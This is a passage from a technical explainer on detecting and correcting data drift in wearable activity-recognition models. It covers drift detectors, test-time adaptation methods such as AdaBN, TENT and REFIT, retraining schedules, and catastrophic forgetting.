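2. For each batch, it finds the centre (the average of the windows' features) and calculates the average distance *E* of the windows from that centre.
3. On the training data, it calculates the mean of *E* for each activity and the mean moving range *R̄*, which is the average difference between one batch and the next.
4. In use, it raises an alarm for an activity when *E* falls outside the range mean(*E*) ± 2.66 · *R̄*.

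For independent, normally distributed values, 2.66 · *R̄* is about three standard deviations. The idea behind the chart is that a batch labelled "walking" becomes more spread out when it starts to include windows from other activities.

In one test, Bashir and colleagues trained a model on one person's smartphone data, then gave it more data from the same person followed by data from someone else. The alarms matched the activities with errors:

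| Predicted activity | Share mislabelled | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 15% | Yes |
| Walking upstairs | 49% | Yes |
| Walking downstairs | 0% | No |
| Sitting | 32% | Yes |
| Standing | 26% | Yes |
| Lying | 0% | No |

Bashir and colleagues also compared UDetect with DDM on another dataset, using a model trained on one person. On data from three other people, UDetect raised 8, 9 and 6 alarms, while DDM raised 0, 4 and 3 despite having the true labels. They take this as evidence that UDetect is more accurate, because the model performed badly on all three people. But each test contained only one known change, the switch to a new person, so a higher count doesn't show better detection. A change of person is also larger and more sudden than most changes in one wearer's movements.

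UDetect measures distances from the centre of the new batch, not the old centre. If a replacement watch adds the same offset to a feature in every window, the centre moves with the windows and *E* stays the same. UDetect can then detect the change only if the offset causes the model to mix up activities. The lower limit is also useless when it is negative, as it was for sitting in the second dataset (−2,418), because an average distance can't be below zero.

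### Disagreement between similar models

Several classifiers can fit the same training data equally well but differ on unfamiliar signals. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use this to look for harmful shifts while ignoring harmless ones. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

1. **Train.** The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a distribution of possible scores for each window instead of one fixed set. Sampling from it gives many slightly different sets of predictions, and the average serves as the main model.
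2. **Calibrate.** They draw many batches from held-out data. For each batch, they take *K* sets of sampled predictions, calculate how often each set disagrees with the main model, and record the highest rate.
3. **Deploy.** The device calculates the same highest rate for a batch of new data and raises an alarm if it exceeds nearly all the rates from calibration.

For a batch of *m* windows, with sampled predictions *ŷ* and main predictions *ȳ*, the recorded value is:

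*φ* = max over *k* of (number of windows where *ŷᵢ*⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ *ȳᵢ*) / *m*

If *φ* exceeds 12% in only one in ten calibration batches, and the accepted false alarm rate is 10%, D3M raises an alarm whenever *φ* exceeds 12% in a new batch. The device doesn't need to store the training data or do any further training, which suits a watch with limited memory.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on data where they knew the model performed worse than before. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm for each number of new examples.

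| New data | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results had a standard deviation of up to 33 percentage points across ten runs, so the apparent drop from 38% to 25% is weak evidence of a real difference. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small batches make D3M noisier than other methods.

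D3M's main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms than competing methods when data changed harmlessly. This was tested with a model trained on hospital records from before 2018, which lost little or no performance over the following years. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was tested on groups with more and more older patients, its performance clearly fell, and every method detected the change.

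The proof that disagreement indicates lower accuracy assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same, so it excludes real drift. After the clinic raises its limit, the sampled predictions agree exactly as often as before. D3M better suits a shift such as running on a steep trail, where the labels are familiar but the signals are absent from the training data. None of its tests used wearable data, so its response to correlated windows is unknown.

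### Daily rhythms and the choice of a reference period

People's movements follow daily, weekly and yearly cycles that a detector can mistake for lasting drift. *Large-scale assessment of physical activity in a population* (Weber, van Hees and colleagues, 2024) analysed a week of data from each of 63,236 German adults. The table shows the men's average ENMO, a measure of activity that subtracts 1 g from total acceleration.

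| Comparison | Lower average | Higher average |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 3.3 mg (midnight to 6 a.m.) | 18.5 mg (noon to 6 p.m.) |
| Part of the week | 11.5 mg (weekend) | 12.1 mg (weekdays) |
| Season | 11.4 mg (winter) | 12.5 mg (summer) |

A detector that compared each six-hour period with the previous one would raise an alarm every morning. Overall activity differs much less between weekdays and weekends, but the average hides changes in what people do. In British wrist data, *Statistical machine learning of sleep and physical activity phenotypes from sensor data* found a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations in overall activity, while sleep was 0.35 standard deviations longer at weekends.

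Even the smaller difference can trigger a sensitive test. For normally distributed values, it corresponds to a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 0.020, just above the threshold of 0.019 for two samples of 10,000 measurements each. A company that compared 10,000 customers' weekdays with another 10,000 customers' weekends could therefore get a drift alarm just because people move differently on weekends.

The reference period suggested earlier, at least a week, should therefore contain only whole weeks, and the new data should cover the same days and hours. Dillon, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2016), in *Number of Days Required to Estimate Habitual Activity Using Wrist-Worn GENEActiv Accelerometer*, likewise say that activity studies can't ignore the day of the week. Whole weeks don't remove seasonal differences, so a detector with a summer reference may raise an alarm every winter. Once a watch has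 a year of data, the detector can also compare this January with last January.

The age of the reference data also affects how much drift a detector reports. *The Window Dilemma* argues that reported drift depends partly on how the data is split. In its example, a feature's mean rises steadily from 0 to 10. The first half of the recording averages about 2.5 and the second about 7.5, so comparing them shows only half of the change.

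A reference that moves forward every day can hide slow drift. When the arm swing in the earlier example becomes gentler over 50 days, the means fall by 0.001 g a day. Comparing each day with the one before would rarely detect this, because detection needs a difference of about 0.005 g even with 10,000 windows from each day. Comparing day 50 with a fixed reference from before the change shows the full drop of 0.05 g.

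Features that only increase with time, such as a running total of steps, should be left out whatever the reference. Oda warns that they make any two periods look different even if the wearer's behaviour is stable.

Developers can set the alarm threshold from the wearer's own week-to-week variation instead of a formula. Eight ordinary weeks give 28 pairs to compare. If the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between any two weeks is 0.06, a threshold slightly above 0.06 makes more sense than the formula's 0.019. This allows for correlated windows and normal changes in routine, though eight weeks may not include a holiday or an illness. Developers also need at least a few labelled windows from those weeks to check that the model was accurate then, because later comparisons detect only changes and would miss errors that were already present.

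## Correcting a deployed model without retraining it

Test-time adaptation can correct some kinds of drift without retraining, by adjusting the deployed model or its inputs with unlabelled data collected during use. *Optimization-Free Test-Time Adaptation for Cross-Person Activity Recognition* (2023) gives the usual rules: the method does not change the original training, has no access to the training data, and processes new data once, in the order it arrives.

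One of the two main methods adjusts how the model processes the new signals, for example by updating the averages it uses to scale them. The other works out how the signals have changed and reverses the change before they reach the model. Both rely on an assumption about the drift instead of labeled data, and can reduce accuracy when that assumption is wrong.

### Adjusting the model to new signals

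Many neural networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each internal feature on a standard scale:

output = *γ* · (*x* − *m*) / *s* + *β*

Here *m* and *s* are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and *γ* and *β* are learned parameters. Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) replaces *m* and *s* with values from the wearer's data and leaves everything else unchanged.

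This cancels a simple change in a feature's scale or level. If a new device multiplies the feature by *k* and adds *b*, its mean becomes *km* + *b* and its standard deviation becomes *ks*, so the normalised value stays the same:

((*kx* + *b*) − (*km* + *b*)) / (*ks*) = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Tang tested AdaBN with artificial sensor errors. Offsets reduced a frozen model's accuracy from 84.3% to 33.7%, and AdaBN raised it to 86.0%. Gain errors reduced accuracy to 39.8%, and AdaBN raised it to 80.1%. AdaBN probably recovered less accuracy after gain errors because the network combines the axes before normalising them, so unequal gains change the combination itself.

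AdaBN assumes that the new data contains roughly the same mix of activities as the training data. In the earlier example of walking and running, the mean of the training data is 0.40 g if the two activities are equally common, which is also the model's threshold. Recalculating the mean therefore moves the threshold to the new mean:

| What changes | New threshold | Error, frozen model | Error, AdaBN |
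|---|---|---|---|
| Both activities' means fall by 0.05 g | 0.35 g | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Running rises from 50% to 80% of windows | 0.46 g | 2.3% | 17.0% |
| The wearer only walks | 0.30 g | 2.3% | 50.0% |

AdaBN fully corrects the first change but adds errors in the other two cases, where the frozen model was still accurate. When the wearer only walks, the new threshold falls in the middle of the walking readings, so the model labels half of them "running".

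TENT also updates the normalisation statistics, then adjusts *γ* and *β* to make the model's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* · ln *pᵢ*

After each batch of windows, TENT changes the parameters slightly to lower the average entropy of the model's predictions. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for three activities have an entropy of 1.03, while 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03 have an entropy of 0.36. The update helps if the predictions are mostly right, but makes the model more confident in its errors if they are mostly wrong.

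Prototype classifiers replace the model's last layer. One such method, T3A, averages the internal features of windows that the model gives the same label with high confidence. This average is the activity's prototype, and each new window gets the label of the prototype it most resembles. If a new wearer's walking features differ slightly from those in training, the walking prototype moves towards the new wearer's features. The method relies on the confident labels being mostly correct. *Optimization-Free Test-Time Adaptation for Cross-Person Activity Recognition* introduces OFTTA, which combines prototypes with updated normalisation.

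Earlier research often changed the whole network, using labelled data from the old sensor position and unlabelled data from the new one. Chang, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Study of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Robust Human-Activity Recognition*, started with a model trained on a sensor in a thigh pocket. Its F1 score was 0.94 at the thigh but only 0.05 at the forearm. They compared three remedies in 108 tests:

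- training on artificially rotated, rescaled and time-stretched signals
- training the network to produce similar features for both positions, as measured by MMD
- training it to produce features from which a second network can't identify the position

Chang and colleagues caution against treating such methods as a "silver bullet", because their accuracy drops sharply when hidden assumptions about the data fail. In one example, the adapted model largely stopped recognising jumping. Jumping made up only 5% of the data, so an F1 score pooled over all windows barely changed.

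### Estimating a shift and reversing it

*Unsupervised adaptation to on-body sensor displacement in acceleration-based activity recognition* (Bayati, Millán and Chavarriaga, 2011) assumes that moving a sensor shifts the features of every window by the same unknown amount. Its classifier estimates this shift with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the labels and updating the estimate of the shift.

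In the example of walking and running, suppose both means have fallen by 0.05 g. A typical running window now reads 0.45 g, and the model still gives running a probability of 98%. Running used to average 0.50 g, so this window suggests a shift of about −0.05 g. Subtracting that shift from later readings brings the error back down from 8.0% to 2.3%. But if the means fell by 0.20 g, a typical running window would read 0.30 g, the same as a typical walking window before the change, so the procedure would label it "walking" and find no shift.

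Bayati and colleagues tested the method on five hand gestures recorded by six accelerometers along the forearm. When they trained a classifier on one sensor and tested it on a neighbouring one, adaptation raised accuracy from 46.1% to 68.1%. When they trained and tested on the same sensor, adaptation lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 94.4%. In a second test with leg exercises, adaptation made little difference for neighbouring sensors.

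They describe the change as covariate shift, but under the definitions used here it is real drift. This may explain why a competing method, which corrects for covariate shift by reweighting the training data, reached only 48.0% on the gestures. *Unsupervised adaptation for acceleration-based activity recognition* (Chavarriaga, Bayati and Millán, 2013) extended the tests to artificially rotated sensors and found that adaptation substantially reduced the loss of accuracy.

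### How REFIT corrects a moved or turned sensor

REFIT, which Tang introduced in October 2026, looks for a change in the sensor's axes instead of a general shift in its features. It treats a moved or turned sensor as a transform **A** of the three axes:

new acceleration = **A** · (old acceleration)

new rotation rate = det(**A**) · **A** · (old rotation rate)

The determinant, det(**A**), is +1 if the sensor has turned and −1 if its new position mirrors the old one, as when a watch moves to the other wrist. Turning a sensor therefore changes the accelerometer and gyroscope axes in the same way, but mirroring it changes them differently. If the mirror is perpendicular to the y axis, the accelerometer's y reading changes sign, as do the gyroscope's x and z readings. Similarly, a wheel's reflection turns the same way as the wheel if the axle is perpendicular to the mirror, but the opposite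 way if the axle is parallel to it.

A box-shaped sensor on a strap can sit in 24 orientations, with any of six faces against the body and four directions for each face. Each orientation corresponds to a signed permutation, which reorders the axes and may reverse some of them. Adding the mirror images gives 48. REFIT tries each candidate correction **Q** and calculates how far the corrected signals differ from the training data:

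*D*(**Q**) = ‖**Q**μ′ − μ‖² / ‖μ‖² + ‖**QΣ′Q**ᵀ − **Σ**‖² / ‖**Σ**‖² + (the same covariance term for the gyroscope)

Here μ is the mean acceleration in the training data and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each axis varies and how the axes vary together. The primed symbols are the same quantities for the wearer's new data. The mean mostly shows the direction of gravity, and the covariances show the directions of movement.

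Suppose a sensor's mean acceleration in training was (0.10, 0.90, 0.20) g, with variances of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01 g² on the x, y and z axes. The wearer then puts the sensor back rotated by a quarter turn, so the x axis now measures what −y did before, and the y axis measures what x did. The mean becomes (−0.90, 0.10, 0.20) g, and the variances become 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 g². The table compares three of the 24 candidates, leaving out the gyroscope and assuming that the axes vary independently.

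| Correction | Corrected mean (g) | Corrected variances (g²) | Mean term | Covariance term | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y, z), no change | (−0.90, 0.10, 0.20) | 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 | 1.91 | 0.51 | 2.42 |
| (z, −x, −y) | (0.20, 0.90, −0.10) | 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| (y, −x, z) | (0.10, 0.90, 0.20) | 0.04, 0.09, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third corrections both put gravity back on the y axis. The variances help to tell them apart, because the second swaps the movement on the other two axes. REFIT selects the third, which restores the original signals. With real data, *D* would not reach exactly zero, because people's movements and the fit of the strap also vary.

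If the kind of change is unknown, REFIT first has to identify it. It considers six families: rotations, reflections, reordered channels, reversed signs, changed gains and changed offsets. It describes each sensor's signals with 45 statistics, including correlations between the accelerometer and gyroscope that help to tell a reflection from a rotation. It then splits the wearer's windows at random into two halves, fits each family to one half and measures the improvement on the other:

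reduction = (mismatch before − mismatch after) / mismatch before

If the best rotation lowers the mismatch from 10 to 2 and the best set of offsets lowers it only to 7, the reductions are 80% and 30%, so REFIT identifies a rotation. Testing on the other half keeps REFIT from choosing a flexible family just because it fits random variation. REFIT makes no correction if the original mismatch is within the normal range for people in the training data.

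In tests that included artificial changes and unmoved sensors, REFIT made the right identification 74.9% of the time. Choosing the correction that made the model most confident was right 46.4% of the time, and it applied a correction to 65.3% of the sensors that had not changed.

After correcting the axes, REFIT updates the normalisation statistics as AdaBN does, to adjust for small differences in the strap and in how the wearer moves. It then estimates the model's accuracy with average thresholded confidence. If the estimate is too low for the application, REFIT discards the predictions and prompts the wearer to return the sensor to its original position.

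### How much accuracy REFIT restores

Tang compared REFIT with other label-free methods on people not in the training data. SHOT, one of the strongest competitors, uses the network's own predictions as labels to adjust its feature layers. The first row uses REALDISP, a dataset in which people attached some of the sensors themselves.

| Test | Frozen model | AdaBN | TENT | SHOT | REFIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
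| Sensors re-attached | 54.7% | 80.8% | 81.0% | 82.7% | 95.5% |
| Sensor on the other side of the body | 44.2% | Not applicable | 44.2% | 50.3% | 70.5% |
| Simulated turn to one of 24 orientations, plus a small misalignment | 20.7% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 31.8% | 86.1% |
| Simulated turn to any orientation | 19.4% | 37.0% | 37.9% | 30.5% | 64.0% |

AdaBN recovered much of the accuracy lost when sensors were re-attached, but it could not return the signals to the right axes. For one person with three turned sensors, accuracy was 58.6% with AdaBN and 99.3% with REFIT. REFIT works less well when a sensor can sit at any angle, because even the closest of REFIT's 24 orientations typically leaves an error of about 42 degrees.

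The tests on the other side of the body used five datasets in which people wore sensors on both sides at once. No public dataset records people before and after they switch sides, so these results also reflect any difference in how the two sides move. The best correction Tang could choose using true labels reached 75.1%, so REFIT came within five percentage points of what this kind of correction can achieve.

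Although simpler, a fixed mirror correction doesn't suit every device, because devices differ in how their axes are arranged. On one of the five datasets, a mirror that suited the other four reversed the wrong axes and lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 36.3%. REFIT searched all 48 candidates and reached 58.5%. A wider search can also lower accuracy. Re-attached sensors can only be rotated, and allowing mirror images for them reduced accuracy from 95.5% to 86.2%.

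Correcting the axes cannot make a sensor on the ankle record the movement of the wrist. When Tang tested models on sensors from other body locations, correcting the axes restored accuracy to near its normal level in only 1.4% of cases. The accuracy estimate is therefore essential for identifying failed corrections. In a test of all the real placement shifts, a simple rule based on the estimate kept 85.2% of the successful corrections and rejected 95.2% of the failures. The model was 83.1% accurate in the cases the rule kept and 27.5% accurate in those it rejected.

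REFIT also needs data from a mix of activities. On one dataset, it reached 85.1% accuracy after calibration on 256 randomly chosen windows, but only 50.1% after calibration on 256 consecutive windows, which covered about 21 minutes. All the recordings came from scripted activities, so its performance in daily life, where people mostly sit or lie down, is unknown. It can also treat an unusual wearer's data as if it came from a turned sensor. In the simulated tests, it wrongly corrected at least one unmoved sensor for 18 of 116 people, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 49.4 percentage points for nine of them.

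### Why long runs of one activity cause trouble

Researchers developed many adaptation methods for photographs that arrive in random order, so each batch contains a mix of categories. A wearable might instead record an hour of sitting, then ten minutes of walking. During the hour of sitting, AdaBN treats the statistics of sitting as those of all activities, and TENT can lower the entropy of its predictions by making "sitting" more likely for every signal. When the wearer stands up, the model may still confidently output "sitting", and the next update reinforces the error.

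Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PI-TTA*, tested this with a stream of 1,000 steps of walking, then 1,000 of climbing stairs and 1,000 of sitting. They also regularly tested each model on a separate set containing all the activities. On the USC-HAD dataset, TENT adapted the model to each activity at the expense of the others, and accuracy on the separate set fell from 58.5% at the start to 32.1% after the walking, 15.4% after the stairs and 8.2% after the sitting.

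PI-TTA, the method they introduced in April 2026, still lowers entropy but adds three penalties to keep the updates physically plausible:

- **Gravity:** the average acceleration, as represented inside the adapted model, should stay between 0.9 and 1.1 g and not gradually change direction.
- **Continuity:** the model's features should change smoothly from one window to the next, with a weaker penalty when the activity seems to have changed.
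- **Frequency:** the mix of fast and slow movement should stay close to its recent average.

With TENT, the gravity value reached 13.2 g, a sign that the updates had distorted the model's signals to make its predictions more confident. With PI-TTA, the value stayed near 1 g, and accuracy on the separate set ended at 59.1%. The gravity penalty mainly keeps the updates stable. Like the earlier check against gravity, it can't show which way a watch has turned.

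The next table shows the average change in accuracy over the three activities, in percentage points, compared with a model left alone.

| Dataset | TENT | PI-TTA |
|---|---|---|
| USC-HAD | +3.9 | +9.1 |
| PAMAP2 | −11.1 | +4.2 |
| mHealth | −11.1 | +8.8 |

It is uncertain how far TENT's accuracy falls on USC-HAD, because Li and colleagues report 54.9% during the sitting phase in the comparison above but 12.4% in another. The drop also depends on the size of each update. In a further test, TENT's accuracy during the sitting phase was 45.2% with the smallest updates and 5.2% with updates 100 times larger, while PI-TTA's stayed between 58.5% and 61.6%.

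PI-TTA takes more computation than an unchanged model. On a phone processor, each step took 45.1 milliseconds instead of 15.2 and used about three times as much energy. Updating once every ten batches reduced the average time per step to 18.1 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Zhou, Xie and Jie (2026), in *Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition*, treat long runs of one activity as useful information. Their method, SIGHT, which dates from May 2026, assumes that an activity will continue unless the signals suggest otherwise:

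1. It uses the previous prediction to calculate what the model's internal features should look like if the activity continues.
2. It measures the difference *d* between the expected and actual features, from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions, and converts it into a surprise score, *λ* = 1 − exp(−*d*²).
3. It combines the previous prediction, with weight 1 − *λ*, and a set of likely new activities, with weight *λ*. The new activities are those whose prototypes lie in the direction the features have moved, with some preference for activities the wearer does often.
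4. It multiplies the result by the classifier's own probabilities and rescales them to add up to one.

Suppose the previous prediction was 90% sitting and 10% standing, and the classifier now gives 40% and 60%. The features have moved towards standing, so the new activity is 20% likely to be sitting and 80% likely to be standing. If the fluctuation is small and *d* is 0.2, *λ* is 0.04 and the final prediction is 82% sitting, so the label stays the same. If it is large and *d* is 1, *λ* is 0.63 and the final prediction is 64% standing, so the label changes.

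Zhou and colleagues tested SIGHT on everyday recordings in their original order. They trained each model on one person and tested it on another, using six pairs of people from each dataset. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Method | HARTH | CAPTURE-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.669 | 0.414 |
| TENT | 0.685 | 0.413 |
| OFTTA | 0.671 | 0.413 |
| OATTA, which learns how activities follow one another | 0.711 | 0.446 |
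| SIGHT | 0.767 | 0.488 |

Four of the eight competing methods did worse than the frozen model on HARTH, and seven did worse on CAPTURE-24. TENT hardly changed the scores, whereas it collapsed in some of the tests by Li and colleagues. Activities change more naturally in the everyday recordings, and Zhou and colleagues also used small updates.

About a third of SIGHT's average gain on HARTH came from one pair of people, whose score rose from 0.783 to 0.984. Some of the gain may also come from smoothing rather than adapting to a new person. In the original CAPTURE-24 study, smoothing raised a network's score without any adaptation.

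### When the meaning of a signal changes

None of these methods can restore accuracy if the correct label for a signal changes and the unlabelled data shows no sign of it, as with the clinic's new limit for moderate activity in the earlier example. AdaBN would calculate the same statistics as before, and REFIT would detect no new mismatch. TENT could make the model more confident in labels that are now wrong.

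Turning a watch also changes what its readings indicate, but this kind of real drift can be corrected because the watch can turn in only a limited number of ways, and gravity and the pattern of movement help identify which one occurred. Changes in a person's behaviour aren't limited in this way. If an injury makes someone's walking resemble the irregular movement that used to come from sitting, a prototype classifier may add the walking windows to its prototype for sitting, and SIGHT may continue to predict sitting because the signals resemble earlier sitting data. The developer then needs new labels from the wearer or direct knowledge of what changed, such as the clinic's new limit.

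## Retraining: when to update, on which data, and what can go wrong

Retraining changes a model's learned parameters, so a model retrained with new labels can learn what a familiar signal now indicates. The developer has to decide when to update, which data to use and how much of the model to change. For example, a company could send every watch a fully retrained network each spring, or let each watch adjust a small classifier after every labelled workout.

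### When to update

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, done on a fixed schedule, from informed retraining, done when a drift detector raises an alarm. Some systems update continuously, after every labelled example. Periodic retraining is predictable, but it can leave a model out of date for months and also updates it when nothing has changed. Informed retraining updates the model mainly during periods of change, if the detector works. Continuous updating follows change most closely, but it needs a steady supply of labels and leaves no time to test each new version before use.

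*When to Retrain* compared these options on synthetic, network-intrusion and loan data. The synthetic streams had 10,000 examples, and the rule linking inputs to labels changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain a simple linear model 5, 10 or 20 times on recent data, and true labels arrived immediately. The table shows average accuracy after the change for a model that was not updated between retrainings.

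| Policy | Sudden drift | Incremental drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when the recent error rate exceeds a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best when the rule changed once. The error threshold was 27%, only slightly above the normal error rate of 23.8%, so chance alone often triggered retraining. When retraining was quick, the threshold policy retrained 11.7 times on average before the change and never after it. ADWIN retrained too rarely under incremental drift, using only 30% of the retrainings available, because the error rate rose too slowly to produce a clear contrast between old and new results. The alarms did slightly better than the fixed schedule under recurring drift, but the difference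 was not statistically significant.

The cap on retraining makes false alarms especially harmful in this experiment. A developer who could retrain after every alarm would lose less accuracy from an early false alarm. *When to Retrain* suggests testing regular scheduled updates combined with extra updates triggered by alarms.

Training and releasing a model also takes time. In one setting, updates were scheduled every 500 steps but each took 520, so the system skipped every second update and completed about 10 instead of 20. Similarly, a company that plans monthly updates but needs five weeks to prepare each one will release only about half of them.

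Continuous updating beat all of these policies. A model that adjusted itself after every example averaged 77.4% after the change without full retraining, and adding full retraining did not meaningfully improve that result. But this model received the correct label for every example immediately, which almost never happens on a watch.

There is less evidence from wearables. Ha, Sanchez Shiromizu and colleagues (2026), in *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring*, tested daily retraining on a ring that estimates blood pressure from the electrical properties of the finger, not from motion. They trained a separate model for each person, then recorded five of them again on five consecutive days, 3 to 12 months later. After each day, they trained the previous day's model further on all the earlier data and half of the new data, then tested it on the following days.

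Without retraining, a linear regression's error rose from 12.3 to 33.5 mmHg over the five days, while the error of a network with transformer layers, which relate different moments in the signal, rose from 12.2 to 13.4 mmHg. On the third day, the unchanged network had an error of 10.6 mmHg, compared with 17.3 mmHg for a linear regression retrained with the previous day's data. The choice of model therefore mattered more than daily retraining. In the 21-day EMG study described earlier, however, a simple linear method lost the least accuracy, so a model's complexity doesn't reliably indicate how often it will need retraining. The ring study is small, and each retraining required reference readings from a pressure cuff on another finger.

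### How SmarterYou decides

SmarterYou, an authentication system from 2017, uses the model's confidence as its alarm and so needs no labels to trigger retraining. It checks every six seconds whether the person using a phone is its owner, from the accelerometers and gyroscopes of the phone and a paired smartwatch. Lee and Lee (2017), in *Implicit Smartphone User Authentication with Sensors and Contextual Machine Learning*, define the confidence score for window *k* as:

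*CS*(*k*) = **x**ₖᵀ**w**

Here **x**ₖ holds 28 features from the two devices, and **w** holds the weights the classifier has learned for them. A positive score indicates the owner, and a score near zero means the window is close to the boundary between the owner and other people. If the score stays below 0.2 for a sustained period, the phone uploads the owner's latest features to a server, which trains a new model on them and on other people's data.

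For one user, the model's confidence score declined slowly for a week and then stayed below 0.2. This triggered automatic retraining, and the score was back to normal from day 8. A few earlier dips below 0.2 were too short to trigger retraining. The recovery doesn't show that the new model was more accurate, since models are usually more confident on data similar to what they were just trained on.

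### Which data to use

A developer can retrain on recent data only, on the full history, or on recent data plus a small sample of older data. Recent data best reflects how the wearer moves now, but there is less of it and it may lack examples of rare activities. The full history covers more situations but may include labels that no longer apply.

The earlier example of walking and running shows both problems. Suppose the model sets its threshold midway between the average readings for the two activities, and both averages have dropped by 0.05 g. If 80% of the training data comes from before the drop, retraining on all the data moves the threshold only from 0.40 to 0.39 g, and the error is still 5.9%. Retraining on recent data alone moves it to 0.35 g and restores the original error of 2.3%. But if the old arm swing returns, perhaps because the wearer has taken off a heavy coat, a threshold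 of 0.35 g gives an error of 8.0%.

Training on old data sometimes helps. In the 21-day EMG study, classifiers trained on all earlier trials were more accurate than those trained on the five most recent ones. *A Novel Unsupervised Adaptive Learning Method for Long-Term Electromyography (EMG) Pattern Recognition* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) explains why old data can also do harm. A support vector machine that learns in stages keeps mainly the old examples closest to the boundary between two movements. If the boundary moves, those examples are the most likely to have the wrong label.

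Their alternative keeps examples spread across the whole range of signals. When a new window is close to a stored example and the model gives both the same label, the new window replaces the old one. This lets the stored examples follow a slow change, but after a sudden jump, new windows may be too far from the stored examples to replace them.

After a sudden change, the developer also has to decide how long to collect data before retraining. In the walking and running example, ten independent windows of each activity would typically place the new threshold within about 0.011 g of the best value, for an error of about 2.5%. A neural network needs much more data, because it has far more to learn and neighbouring windows aren't independent. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a test of whether enough data has accumulated since a change. On several kinds of data, including motion capture,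 it compares this test with retraining on the latest 128, 512 or 2,048 time steps. The models in that comparison forecast later values instead of recognising activities.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new data alone can make a neural network much worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce errors on the data it receives. If a week of new data contains no cycling, training can change parameters the network needs to recognise cycling.

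Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition*, give the example of a network trained on data from one person after another. Its accuracy on the first person fell from 85% to 40% after training on three more.

One remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier activities or people into the new training data. Another is to add a penalty for changing parameters that mattered before. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common version, minimises:

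*L*(*θ*) = *L*_new(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) · Σ *Fᵢ* · (*θᵢ* − *θᵢ*\*)²

*L*_new is the error on the new data, *θᵢ* is a parameter's new value and *θᵢ*\* is its old one. *Fᵢ* measures how important the parameter was for the old data, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If *λ* is 1, changing a parameter by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the total when *Fᵢ* is 10, but only 0.002 when *Fᵢ* is 0.1. The network therefore learns the new data mostly by changing parameters that mattered little for the old data.

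*Evaluation of Regularization-based Continual Learning Approaches* (2023) describes such penalties as simple and suited to limited computing power. They also avoid storing the wearer's data, but they have performed poorly in activity recognition. *Continual Learning in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Jha, Schiemer and colleagues, 2021) compared ten techniques on eight datasets from accelerometers and sensors in homes. The networks learned activities in successive groups and had to recognise all the activities learned so far. Replay clearly outperformed penalties, which couldn't preserve the old knowledge by themselves. *Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2020) also found that penalties had little or no effect, with or without replay.

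Replay often needed only four to six stored examples per activity, and choosing them at random often worked better than more elaborate methods. Storing them creates a privacy risk, because anyone who obtains the raw windows can study how the wearer moves. Replay can also preserve outdated labels. If the stored windows of running come from before the wearer's arm swing changed, retraining on them moves the threshold back towards its old value. A developer therefore needs to replace stored examples when the meaning of a signal has changed permanently, but keep them when the old pattern is likely to return.

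### How much of the model to change

Retraining every parameter lets a network adapt the most to new data, but it also increases the risk that the network will forget what it learned earlier or overfit a few labelled examples. Training only the last layer reduces both risks and needs less computing power, but the model can then use only the features that the earlier layers already provide.

Rahimi Azghan and colleagues tested both options, along with small added components called gates. The gates multiply each internal feature by a number between 0 and 1, so they can weaken a feature but not replace it. The researchers first trained the network on phone data from 51 people, then on data from eight new people, one at a time. The table shows its average accuracy on the new people, measured on each one right after training on their data and on all eight at the end.

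| What changes with each new person | Accuracy on the new person | Final accuracy on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 96.5% | 56.7% |
| All parameters, with an EWC penalty | 95.6% | 66.2% |
| Last layer only | 93.9% | 76.5% |
| Last layer and gates | 93.8% | 77.7% |
| All parameters, with replay of 500 stored windows | 95.4% | 90.1% |

Freezing most of the network prevented much of the forgetting, and the gates added little. EWC helped on this dataset but made almost no difference on two of the three others. Replay was the most accurate overall. The test windows came from the same recordings as the training windows, which overlapped by half, so the reported accuracy on new people is probably too high.

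The final accuracy matters most for a device that several people share. If a watch has only one owner, its model can safely forget other people, so the accuracy on the new person is more relevant. The options differ by less than three percentage points on that measure. For that owner, the greater risk is that the model forgets activities they haven't done recently.

### ContAuth: a fixed network with a small online classifier

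The authentication system ContAuth (Chauhan, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) updates its two parts at different rates. A large LSTM turns each window of sensor data into 64 to 256 features, and a small linear classifier identifies the person from them. The classifier updates after every window, but the LSTM trains further only after each recording session, when enough data has accumulated. The LSTM still needs these updates because the classifier can use only the features that the LSTM produces.

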